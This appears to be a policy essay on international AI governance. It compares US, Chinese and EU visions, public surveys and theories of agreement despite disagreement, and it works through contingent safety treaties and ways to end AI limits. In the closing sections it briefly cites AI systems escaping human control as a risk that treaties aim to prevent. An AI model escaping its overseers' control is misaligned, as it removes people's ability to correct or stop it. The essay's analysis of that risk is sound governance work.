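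The hardest difference to overcome may be that military and civilian uses of AI are difficult to separate. An atmospheric nuclear test is a distinct event that instruments can detect from far away, so states could ban it without giving up anything they needed. The Baruch Plan dealt with a problem closer to AI's, because the same uranium and many of the same plants could serve a power station or a bomb. The plan concluded that inspectors could not safely tell the two uses apart and that an international body would have to own or manage the plants. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in software can help to repair them or to exploit them, and no inspector can tell from the model alone which its owner intends.

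## Which futures do governments and publics want from AI?

The American and Chinese governments published AI plans three days apart in July 2025, and the plans differ over both what AI is for and who should set the terms for it. By contrast, governments could protect the ozone layer without asking who would run the world afterward, and they agreed to set aside the question of who owns Antarctica.

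### What the official texts promise

The American plan is to win the AI race. The White House's official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* promises that winning this race for "global dominance" will bring Americans security, competitiveness and a new era of human flourishing. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* quotes Trump calling it a security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Neither text defines winning, and if America must also maintain its dominance, the race has no end point.

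In this future, other countries are mainly customers and allies. The administration wants them to adopt American models, chips and standards, and wants to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered them "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), the administration presented partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative to a global framework.

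The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI an "international public good". It promises respect for national sovereignty, support for open-source AI and help for the Global South (mostly poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America). It also names the United Nations as the main channel for governance. Chinese officials call their wider vision a "community with a shared future for humankind". The same vision guides *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), which recommends a system centered on the UN.

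Xi restated the vision at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He wanted AI to stay under human control, and he objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above everyone else's. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

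The day before the speech, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Its founding agreement commits it to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, as 曹 and 孙 reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

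The European Union's starting point for AI policy is the individual. Article 1 of its AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and to protect democracy and the rule of law, among other things. Since 2025 the European Commission has put more weight on technological sovereignty, the ability to build and run important AI systems in Europe without depending on foreign suppliers. These aims can conflict, because strict protections may slow the European companies needed to achieve sovereignty.

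India and many African states want to be able to use and build AI themselves. India gave its AI summit of February 2026 the motto "welfare for all, happiness for all". At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for computing, skills and local AI companies. Many other governments share this goal. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

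### What governments did in Geneva and Shanghai

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 UN member states. The United States sent working-level officials, and White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Xinhua's *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言* (2026) reports that China's delegate, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as each country's right to choose its AI products without pressure to pick a side.

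China used the week to find users for its models. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a huge Chinese delegation at the summit held alongside the dialogue, and a side room where Chinese officials and executives pitched open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere. The heads of the leading American AI companies did not attend.

The size of a delegation is weak evidence of what a government wants from AI. The Trump administration distrusts UN bodies in general and might have sent junior officials whatever the meeting's subject. The coalitions that the two governments are building are better evidence, because building them takes money and diplomatic effort. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after its second summit in June. At that summit, the United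 States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favor of a pro-growth approach to AI.

The United States has not always acted in line with its promise to spread American AI. In June 2026 the administration abruptly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which, Capelouto reports, severely disrupted the foreign companies and governments that used them. A foreign minister could conclude that access to the best American models lasts only as long as Washington allows it. In August the news agency Reuters saw a draft letter that the State Department may never have sent. According to *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, the letter would tell dozens of countries that joining China's AI framework would exclude them from a US-led coalition.

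China's sharing of AI also serves interests that it doesn't mention. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and services and are not mainly trying to reach AGI. Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals, partly because of American export controls, so they compete on efficiency and price. Giving models away attracts users whom they can't win on capability. China may be sincere about sharing, but it would have good reason to favor open models even if it cared nothing for the Global South.

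The Chinese plan makes the UN the main channel, yet China has founded and hosts a separate organization, WAICO. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, evidently did not treat it as a rival. He attended the launch and called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* takes the darker view that China ultimately wants to replace the present international order. WAICO is too new for its record to show which view is right.

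The EU has compromised a little on both of its aims. It postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, and in June it joined Pax Silica, an American project, despite wanting to depend less on foreign technology.

Many smaller countries are dealing with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Cameroon is a founding member of WAICO, but its government is trying out a model for civil servants that runs on an IBM mainframe. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fiber network with Chinese state loans, but the country is developing a model that local startups could build on with either American or Chinese AI. These governments seem to care more about having a choice of suppliers than about either superpower's vision of the future. If Washington sent a letter like the August draft, Kazakhstan might have to give up one of its two memberships.

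At the UN in September, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI, and the United States abstained, as Hallas reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026). Germany had joined Pax Silica three months earlier, so it evidently saw no contradiction between joining an American supply chain and supporting a global overseer. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

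### What publics say they want

Pollsters usually ask people how AI makes them feel, and rarely which future they want. The question about feelings is easier to answer, but the results are harder to turn into policy. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, excitement was more common in Asia and Latin America, and nervousness was more common in Europe and North America.

In the 2024 edition of its survey, Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Some of that difference comes from sampling, since Ipsos's online samples in China and several poorer countries are more urban and better educated than the general population. Across all the countries, 53 percent said that such products made them excited and 50 percent said that they made them nervous,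 so some people must have said both.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, came closer to the dispute over leadership in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). It asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, not including China, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Pew ran the survey before either government published its plan, and trusting a regulator is not the same as wanting its country to lead. Still, the results gave neither superpower grounds to claim that the world's publics had asked for its leadership.

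Americans don't clearly want speed above all in AI development. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 Americans, 80 percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The question did not mention China, and some of the 80 percent might have answered differently if they had been told that a rival would not slow down.

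The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs Global Dialogues in which about 1,000 people from more than 60 countries answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. In 2025, participants tended to trust AI chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives or the companies that make the chatbots. Participants come from online panels, so they probably use AI more than most people.

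In a much larger study, *What 81,000 People Want from AI* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude interview more than 80,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes. The largest group, about 19 percent, wanted help to do better work, while about 9 percent hoped above all for changes in society, such as cures for diseases. The interviewees already used Claude and were talking to it, so the study cannot represent the public. But it suggests that many people's hopes are about their own work, time and money, and these hopes are compatible with any of the official visions. None of these surveys asked people to choose between a world led by their own country and one in which several countries share power.

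### The case for describing a good outcome

Most writing about advanced AI describes what to avoid. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people also need a positive goal. They can reason backward from such a goal to the institutions that might achieve it, whereas "not catastrophe" covers an enormous range of worlds, including some that fall far short of what was possible. A goal can also motivate people whom constant talk of disaster would paralyze.

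The essay sorts existing proposals into five overlapping clusters. In the first, AI creates so much wealth that cooperation brings greater benefits than conflict. In the second, groups live by their own values and everyone has the right to leave. In the third, people postpone permanent choices until they understand them better. In the fourth, humans make a deal with AI systems for a limited share of the universe. In the fifth, AI systems work out what people would want if they reflected carefully.

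Company leaders usually promise something more modest, such as cured diseases and cheap energy. Almost nobody objects to that, but it leaves open who will govern the AI and which country will be the most powerful, since only one can be, even in a very rich world. The essay also argues that most visions skip the transition, when AI is advancing quickly and it is unsettled who will hold power. The official texts skip it too. The American summary promises victory and the Chinese plan harmony, but neither explains how rivals would get safely through the years in which one of them might gain a decisive lead.

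The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that society aim for an intermediate state instead of a final one. In *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, he defines "viatopia" as a state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life but can still see that a good education will help.

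MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians design a perfect society and aim for it, but past utopias often look terrible to later generations. Others would fix the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks that approach will fail when many huge problems arrive together, because it gives no way to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time.

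His provisional list of what a viatopia needs begins with things almost any society would want, whatever its further aims: material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. The American and Chinese governments could probably agree on these. He also adds conditions for choosing well, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. A government that censors political argument would have to change a great deal to meet the last condition.

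### How a vision can do harm

*Mapping Positive Visions* concedes that people agree more easily on what counts as a disaster than on what counts as a good life. If so, governments that start by discussing their ideal futures may find new reasons to distrust each other.

A goal that sounds neutral in general terms can favor one side once someone lists the steps toward it. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) lists ways to keep humanity's options open, and the first is to prevent autocracies from emerging or becoming dominant. Its suggestions include promoting resistance inside existing autocracies to the use of AI for political control, and building communication tools that are hard to censor. There are serious arguments for this, since an autocracy with advanced AI might never fall. But the Chinese Communist Party would regard it as a plan to overthrow the Party.

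One remedy is to make commitments expire. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones opened five years later. He writes that this helped bring in countries other than the United States, which did not have to accept the first terms forever. Under an AI agreement with an end date, governments would need to share a vision for only a few years. The end date would protect a weaker country less if a stronger one used those years to build an unbeatable lead.

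Researchers who study technology and society call the visions that governments adopt "sociotechnical imaginaries", the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for futures that a society collectively holds, publicly performs and builds into its institutions. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that these visions narrow the policies that officials consider. It compares three texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could kill everyone; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to grow without restraint; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which puts marginalized communities first.

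The texts lead to different policies. Someone who expects extinction will want strict global control, while Andreessen treats regulation as an enemy. The third group wants the freedom to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend more pragmatic regulation that depends less on a single story about AI's future.

A 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach examined AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they described different national futures. Bareis and Katzenbach describe a lock-in, in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept. If they are right, a government that has spent years promising its voters dominance will find it hard to accept an outcome in which no country dominates.

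This research shows what the texts contain more reliably than what effects they have. Three manifestos are a small sample, and no one can observe what American policy would have been without the language of a race. A government might also adopt that language because it has already decided to compete. But if leaders persuade their own officials that winning is worth more than the officials had thought, restraint would become harder, as in the earlier race model.

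Some disputes about which future to aim for are disputes about facts. *Mapping Positive Visions* observes that people who mostly fear terrorists with AI will accept more concentrated power, while people who mostly fear a permanent dictatorship will want power spread widely, even if that brings some disorder. Better evidence about the two dangers could reduce their disagreement without changing anyone's values.

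### Where the visions conflict

On several points, governments differ less than their language suggests, and on some others they agree only in wording. The EU calls its AI "human-centric", China calls its approach "people-centered", and the United States promises human flourishing. European law ties "human-centric" to rights that a person can assert against the state, while Xi Jinping ties "people-centered" to shared prosperity and common security.

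"Sovereignty" has at least three meanings. Jia uses it to mean choosing products freely, Helberg to mean contributing to breakthroughs, and the European Commission to mean having capacity at home. A country could have all three, so the dispute over this word makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The table separates differences in wording like this one from real conflicts, which are mainly between the United States and China.

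| Question | What both governments endorse | What they dispute | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Cooperation with other countries | Whether one country should stay permanently ahead | Substance |
| State control of information | AI that reflects good values | Whether a state may decide what a model can say about politics | Substance |
| Openness of models | Open-source AI | Whose models the world should build on | Partly substance |
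| Sharing the gains | Benefits for partner countries | Who decides the terms, and whether poorer countries have a claim | Substance, but open to bargaining |
| Human control | Humans in charge of major military decisions | Little in principle; the details are unsettled | Mostly wording so far |

The deepest conflict is over leadership, because two countries cannot both have unchallenged dominance. China does not claim dominance in its official texts, but it can reject American dominance without wanting its own.

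On information, the American plan orders government testers to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also tells federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models are "free from top-down ideological bias" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to managing AI risks, which critics might also see as political steering. But removing topics from a voluntary guide is much milder than legally requiring adherence to the Core Socialist Values, as China does. The conflict may matter less abroad than at home. Samm Sacks, a China analyst cited by Capelouto, points out that Chinese models sometimes answer questions overseas that they would block in China, and that users of open models can alter the restrictions.

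The American and Chinese governments both praise open models, for overlapping reasons. In its plan, the American government values them partly because they could become global standards, which it wants founded on American values. China sees the same opportunity, and its models have already overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, according to Chan. This is mostly a contest over influence, but it includes a real dispute over copying. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one without permission.

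How to share the gains from AI looks like the easiest matter to settle, since governments can divide money in any proportion. MacAskill suggests that China might be persuaded to let the United States develop superintelligence alone if the United States credibly promised to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. He argues that getting 80 percent of very large gains is much better than having an 80 percent chance of getting all of them.

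A certain 80 percent of the gains and an 80 percent chance of all of them are equal on average, so the choice depends on how much a government values the last fifth. If value rises with the square root of the share, the certain 80 percent is worth 0.89 and the gamble is worth 0.80, so the government will prefer to share. But if it also values being in sole charge, and this adds 0.2 to the worth of having everything, the gamble is worth 0.96 and the government will prefer to race. An offer to share the gains should therefore appeal more to a government that mainly wants growth than to one that mainly wants to lead.

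## Can states cooperate while they disagree about the stakes or the future?

Two governments can sign the same text for different reasons, as Britain and Argentina did with the Antarctic Treaty, which left their territorial claims unsettled. Philosophers and lawyers have studied what sustains such agreements, mostly among citizens and judges within one country. Researchers have since applied their ideas to AI and proposed deals that states could accept despite disagreeing about probabilities as well as values.

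### The same rule for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a free society can stay stable when its citizens hold conflicting religions and philosophies. In a 1987 essay and later in *Political Liberalism*, he proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different moral reasons and don't have to convert one another. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she believes God doesn't want forced worship, and an atheist might support it because he thinks officials have no business judging beliefs.

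Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it would gain nothing by breaking it. His example was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other on similar terms, and either group would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough. People in an overlapping consensus would keep to its principles even if their own side became dominant, because they believe in those principles.

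The difference matters here because AI could change the balance of power quickly. If two governments keep an AI treaty only because neither could win a race, the treaty may fail as soon as one of them pulls ahead. Rawls thought a modus vivendi could develop into something firmer as people who had lived under toleration came to value it, but governments may not have enough time for that to happen.

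The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they can't agree on something abstract, they move to something more particular. Three judges might all make a carmaker pay for faulty brakes, although one wants to deter carelessness, another wants to compensate the victim and the third is following earlier cases. Sunstein opens his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* with John Stuart Mill's similar observation that people who differ about the ultimate standard of conduct often agree about secondary aims.

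People can also agree on an abstract principle and leave its applications open. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that people can write a constitution when they agree on phrases such as "freedom of speech", and can live under it when they agree on particular practices. Governments could agree on principles without agreeing on practices, or the reverse. They might all endorse human control of weapons but disagree about what it requires for every actual weapon, or they might agree that two officers must approve a launch without ever discussing why.

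### Rights without reasons

The best-known international example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. In November 1947, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain explained to a UNESCO conference in Mexico how people with opposed philosophies could support such a document.

In the speech, which he reprinted in *The Range of Reason*, Maritain said that members of UNESCO could agree "not on common speculative notions, but on common practical notions". He was convinced his own justification of human rights was the only true one, but he could work with people equally sure of a different justification because both sides drew the same conclusions about how to act. He also insisted that it mattered which of them was right, and conceded that practical agreement was "the last refuge of intellectual agreement among men".

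Maritain was describing how philosophers reached agreement, though his argument is often taken as an account of how the drafters of the declaration did. The anthropologist Mark Goodale tells the story in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In the spring of 1947, UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires about the basis of human rights to thinkers and institutions around the world, and about 60 replied. A committee of experts summarized the replies in a report for the UN commission that was drafting the declaration. Most of the commission's members apparently did not know about the survey, and the commission voted 8 to 4 not to circulate the report or use it in the drafting.

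The Universal Declaration of Human Rights left open the reasons for the rights it lists. In 1948 Brazil wanted the first article to say that people are created in the image of God. The Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, argued against including such claims, and the final text mentions neither God nor nature as the source of rights. No state voted against the declaration, though eight abstained.

But the declaration was not binding, and the disagreement returned when governments tried to write a binding version. They could not agree on how civil and political rights related to economic and social ones, so they wrote two treaties, finished only in 1966. The United States ratified the treaty on civil and political rights in 1992 but has never ratified the other. China ratified the economic and social treaty in 2001 but has only signed the civil and political one.

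Maritain also assumed more common ground than people who cite him sometimes notice. He located the shared practical principles in the consciousness of "free peoples", and the Christian and the rationalist in his example both believed in democracy. So his argument does not show that a democracy and a one-party state will reach the same practical conclusions about what an AI model may say.

### Applying the idea to AI

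In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) draw on the work of both Rawls and Sunstein. They propose that every civilian AI system should respect negative human rights. These rights protect people from interference and include the rights not to be killed, tortured or robbed. Nations justify these protections on religious, ethical or political grounds, but the protections are largely the same. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that even an authoritarian government would not want dangerous machines violating such rights in its streets.

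They concede that charters of rights are abstract because abstraction makes agreement easier. They propose naming a particular court or similar body as the judge. An AI system's behavior would comply if that body would rule that it did, and developers would train systems to predict its rulings. The parties would then need to agree on who decides, but not on a theory. For Washington and Beijing, however, choosing a common judge might be as hard as choosing a common theory, and the proposal does not cover military AI.

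Bajgar and Horenovsky build on work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors, who in 2020 applied overlapping consensus to cooperation on AI between East Asia and the West. Ó hÉigeartaigh's group argued that people often underestimate how much mistrust comes from misunderstandings rather than from real disagreements about values. For example, in its 2017 AI plan, China aimed to become "a primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Some English translations changed this to "the world's primary" center, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told an audience that China planned to dominate the industry.

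Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors argued that governments can share norms even where their values really differ, as Buddhists and Western liberals can both support human rights. Critics had objected that norms with such varied foundations would have too little content to mean much. The co-authors replied that a norm is stronger if several traditions support it independently. That is plausible for a norm that stays the same, but less clear for one that governments will have to revise.

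Their account fits some disputes better than others. A better translation can correct a false belief about Chinese ambitions, and different philosophies can support the same privacy rule. But neither better translation nor shared rules help much when one government wants to stay permanently ahead and the other refuses to accept it, because their conflict is over relative position.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to people who advise on AI policy. Some concentrate on harms that already occur, such as biased algorithms, while others worry about far more capable systems. Stix and Maas suggested that the two camps set their disagreement aside when it is unlikely to be resolved soon and action is urgent. Both could, for instance, support limits on military AI or rules against AI-made disinformation. As a warning, they cited a public quarrel in 2003 between the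 nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, which may have reduced their field's influence over policy.

They acknowledged that such alliances have limits. An agreement that nobody has fully thought through can break down without warning over a new question. It can also cut short a debate that would have led both camps to a better policy, or settle on phrases such as "responsible AI" that commit nobody to anything. States may also fear that a rival will use the time to gain military superiority, a fear these camps don't have about each other.

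### Agreements that depend on the answer

The ideas of Rawls, Sunstein and Maritain mainly help people who disagree about values or theories. Governments that disagree about a probability can make a contingent agreement, in which duties begin or end when a specified event or test result occurs. Film contracts sometimes work this way. An actor who expects a hit and a studio that expects a flop can agree to give the actor a large share of any profits, because the actor expects to receive it and the studio expects not to pay.

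Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty of this kind. It would cover any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power. The thresholds in the plans they review differ by a factor of 10,000, so their treaty would leave the level to a network of public safety institutes. The institutes would examine each model during development, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and to be effective it would need to include both the United States and China.

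This original example shows why governments with very different forecasts might sign an agreement. Government A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the next generation of models is dangerous, while Government B puts the chance at 5 percent. If the models are dangerous and development continues, each country loses 100. A pause prevents this, but each country then loses 20 in delayed benefits. With testing, each loses 1, and the example assumes for now that the tests are always accurate.

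| Policy | A's expected loss | B's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60 | 5 |
| Pause now, without testing | 20 | 20 |
| Test, and pause only if the models are dangerous | 13 | 2 |

B would never accept an immediate pause, because it prefers the risks of going without one. But both governments prefer the contingent treaty to either alternative. A signs because it thinks the tests will probably lead to a pause, and B signs because it thinks they almost certainly won't.

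The treaty still requires some agreement about the danger, but much less than an immediate pause does. A government gains from the immediate pause only if it puts the danger above 20 percent, but from the contingent treaty if it puts the danger above 1.25 percent. If B put it at 1 percent, it would not even pay for the tests. Scholefield and colleagues say their own proposal may also require the public and policymakers to change how they see the risk. They recommend incident reporting partly because people may not act until they have seen harm.

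### When the test is unreliable

Much of the argument between A and B would now be about the test. If it wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models, A's expected loss rises by 0.8 and B's by 1.9, because B thinks the models are nearly always safe. B would refuse to sign if the test flagged more than about 16 percent of safe models. If the test instead misses 10 percent of dangerous models, A's expected loss rises by 4.8 but B's by only 0.4. A will therefore press for a sensitive test and B for one that rarely flags models.

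An alarm would not make their forecasts agree either. If it never missed a real danger and had a 10 percent chance of going off when there was none, hearing it should raise A's estimate of the danger from 60 to 94 percent and B's from 5 to 34 percent. B would still have a reason to pause, since its expected loss from carrying on would now be 34. However, if getting ahead while A paused were worth an extra 15 to B, B would do better to break the treaty.

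Real tests are much less reliable than the one in the table. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British safety institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably harmless, but one that can may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. He suggests tests that would convince even doubters, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would have fewer false alarms, so it might persuade a government like B to cooperate.

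Governments would also have to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Righetti assumes that regulators must show a model is dangerous, so a model would go ahead if the evidence were in doubt. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that it is safe, which would stop the same model. The proposed treaty calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable. It therefore doesn't settle what happens when they are unsure, and A and B would want opposite rules for that case.

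### Not knowing who will win

Contingent agreements deal with disagreement about danger. Governments that want different futures also have to settle who will hold power and who will benefit. An argument associated with Oran Young, one of the political scientists who compared the 23 environmental regimes, is that fair terms are easier to reach while nobody knows who will gain the most.

In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), Young asked why states manage to build institutions for some shared problems but fail for others that look similar. He answered with a model he called institutional bargaining. States negotiating long-lasting rules often can't predict how those rules will affect them, so they have reason to choose rules they could live with in any position. This is the veil of uncertainty, an idea he took from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. It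 resembles Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be, except that real negotiators know who they are and are unsure only about what will happen to them.

Suppose AI will bring two states total benefits of 100 if they cooperate. If they race, racing wastes 20 and the winner takes the other 80. With even chances of winning, each state expects 40 from a race, so both would prefer an equal split of 50 each. If both know that one state has a 75 percent chance of winning, that state expects 60 from racing and will reject the equal split. Both would still do better with a 70 to 30 split than with a race, so a known lead can rule out equal terms while leaving other deals possible.

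Overconfidence is worse because it can rule out any deal. If each state believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 from racing. Together they would need 112, and there is only 100 to divide. Uncertainty about who would win therefore helps only if the governments acknowledge it.

States can also create such uncertainty on purpose. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) formalizes the veil with correlated strategies, in which players tie their choices to a shared signal. For example, two states might need one monitoring station, and each hopes the other will pay for it. If they agree to let a coin toss decide who builds it, they have equal prospects before the toss and avoid ending up with two stations or none. This works when the cost is modest, but a state that lost a coin toss for control of advanced AI would have strong reasons to ignore the result.

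States already have some idea of who is ahead in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. It is less certain who will lead when much more powerful systems arrive, and predictions about such leads have been badly wrong before, as General Groves's was about the Soviet bomb. This is a problem for the view that states should agree on the stakes before they cooperate. Evidence about the danger will probably improve as AI advances, but by then everyone may know who is winning, which could make cooperation harder.

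### If there is plenty for everyone

Drexler, the nanotechnology researcher, has a different argument for why rivals might share. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he asked what would happen to competition over resources if AI multiplied those resources by a thousand. The title combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and refers to futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

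Drexler starts by observing that extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot. He represents this with a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of wealth adds the same value. Suppose two states each have half of the world's resources. They could split a larger total equally, or one of them could try to take 90 percent of it.

If the total grows by half, a state that takes 90 percent ends up with 2.7 times what it started with, compared with 1.5 times under an equal split. On the logarithmic scale, its gain is about two and a half times what it would be under an equal split, and the other state ends up worse off than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, the state that takes 90 percent ends up with 1,800 times what it started with, compared with 1,000 times under an equal split. Its gain on the logarithmic scale is only about 9 percent larger, and the other state still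 ends up with 200 times what it started with.

A grab for 90 percent could also start a fight. Suppose that a failed grab leaves the state with only what it has now. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 41 percent when resources grow by half, or at least 92 percent when they grow a thousandfold. If failure could mean a devastating war, the attempt would be even less attractive.

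The argument depends on governments making one decision about the whole gain. In a 2024 essay of the same title, Drexler notes that a series of small decisions differs from a single transformative one. If resources double every year for ten years, they also grow about a thousandfold, but a state that looks only at the coming year needs just a 54 percent chance of success to justify a grab. Leaders who plan for the next election or budget may never see the choice as Drexler describes it.

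Drexler's argument allows governments to want quite different things and still prefer to share, but only if they agree that AI will bring far more than anyone has now. In 2018 he said that policymakers would not yet seriously discuss what was technically realistic.

Sharing is least attractive when the good is power itself. Two countries can both become a thousand times richer, but only one can be dominant, and dominance is the goal of the American plan for AI. Drexler admits that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He is more hopeful about security. He says countries with unequal resources could each build defenses strong enough to be safe from the other, though he leaves the proof to further work. Without such defenses, the poorer country would be relying on the richer one's promise not to use its advantage, however well off both were.

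### When the reasons matter again

The main objection to agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it is that the parties need those reasons to apply it. A text covers the cases its drafters thought of. When a new case comes up, the parties ask what the rule was for, and if they signed for different purposes, they will get different answers. The agreement then fails in the hard cases, where they need it most. Leaving the reasons open may also hide how little the parties agreed on, so each feels cheated when the other reads the text differently.

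Technology often produces hard cases. Suppose two governments agree to test every model before its release, one to stop terrorists from getting dangerous tools and the other to prevent humans from losing control of AI. A company then builds a powerful model and uses it only internally, for research. The first government sees no problem because the model hasn't been released, but the second may consider a model that can improve AI in private the most dangerous kind.

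A limit on AI development raises the problem even without a surprise, because somebody has to decide when to end it. Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Few people want to give up the benefits of better AI forever, so the parties would raise the cap once it was safe. Finke points out that to judge whether the danger has passed, they must agree on why they limited AI, not only on the goal of limiting it.

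His list of possible reasons includes AI systems escaping control, engineered pandemics, a breakdown of military deterrence and mass unemployment. Suppose that after four years researchers find a dependable way to control very capable AI systems. A government that joined because it feared losing control will want to lift the cap. One that feared unemployment will want to keep it, because controllable AI might replace workers even faster. A third, which joined quietly hoping to catch up with the leader, will find a reason to delay. All three have kept their word, and the agreement's text doesn't settle whether to lift the cap. They postponed the question of aims to get the agreement, and now they face it while one of them is losing money by waiting.

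Earlier treaties offer limited guidance on when restrictions on AI should end. Finke examined nine, including the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None specifies conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave. This was a smaller problem for the ozone treaties because hardly anyone wanted CFCs back, whereas governments would want advanced AI back as soon as they thought it was safe.

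### How could a limit end?

Finke compares several ways to decide when to loosen a cap. The table summarizes his assessment.

| What loosens the limit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Easy to verify, with many precedents | The danger may not have passed |
| No serious AI incidents | Fairly easy to verify | More capable systems might still be unsafe, and someone could stage an incident |
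| Approval by a council of experts | Experts can weigh several risks together | Governments may disagree with the council |
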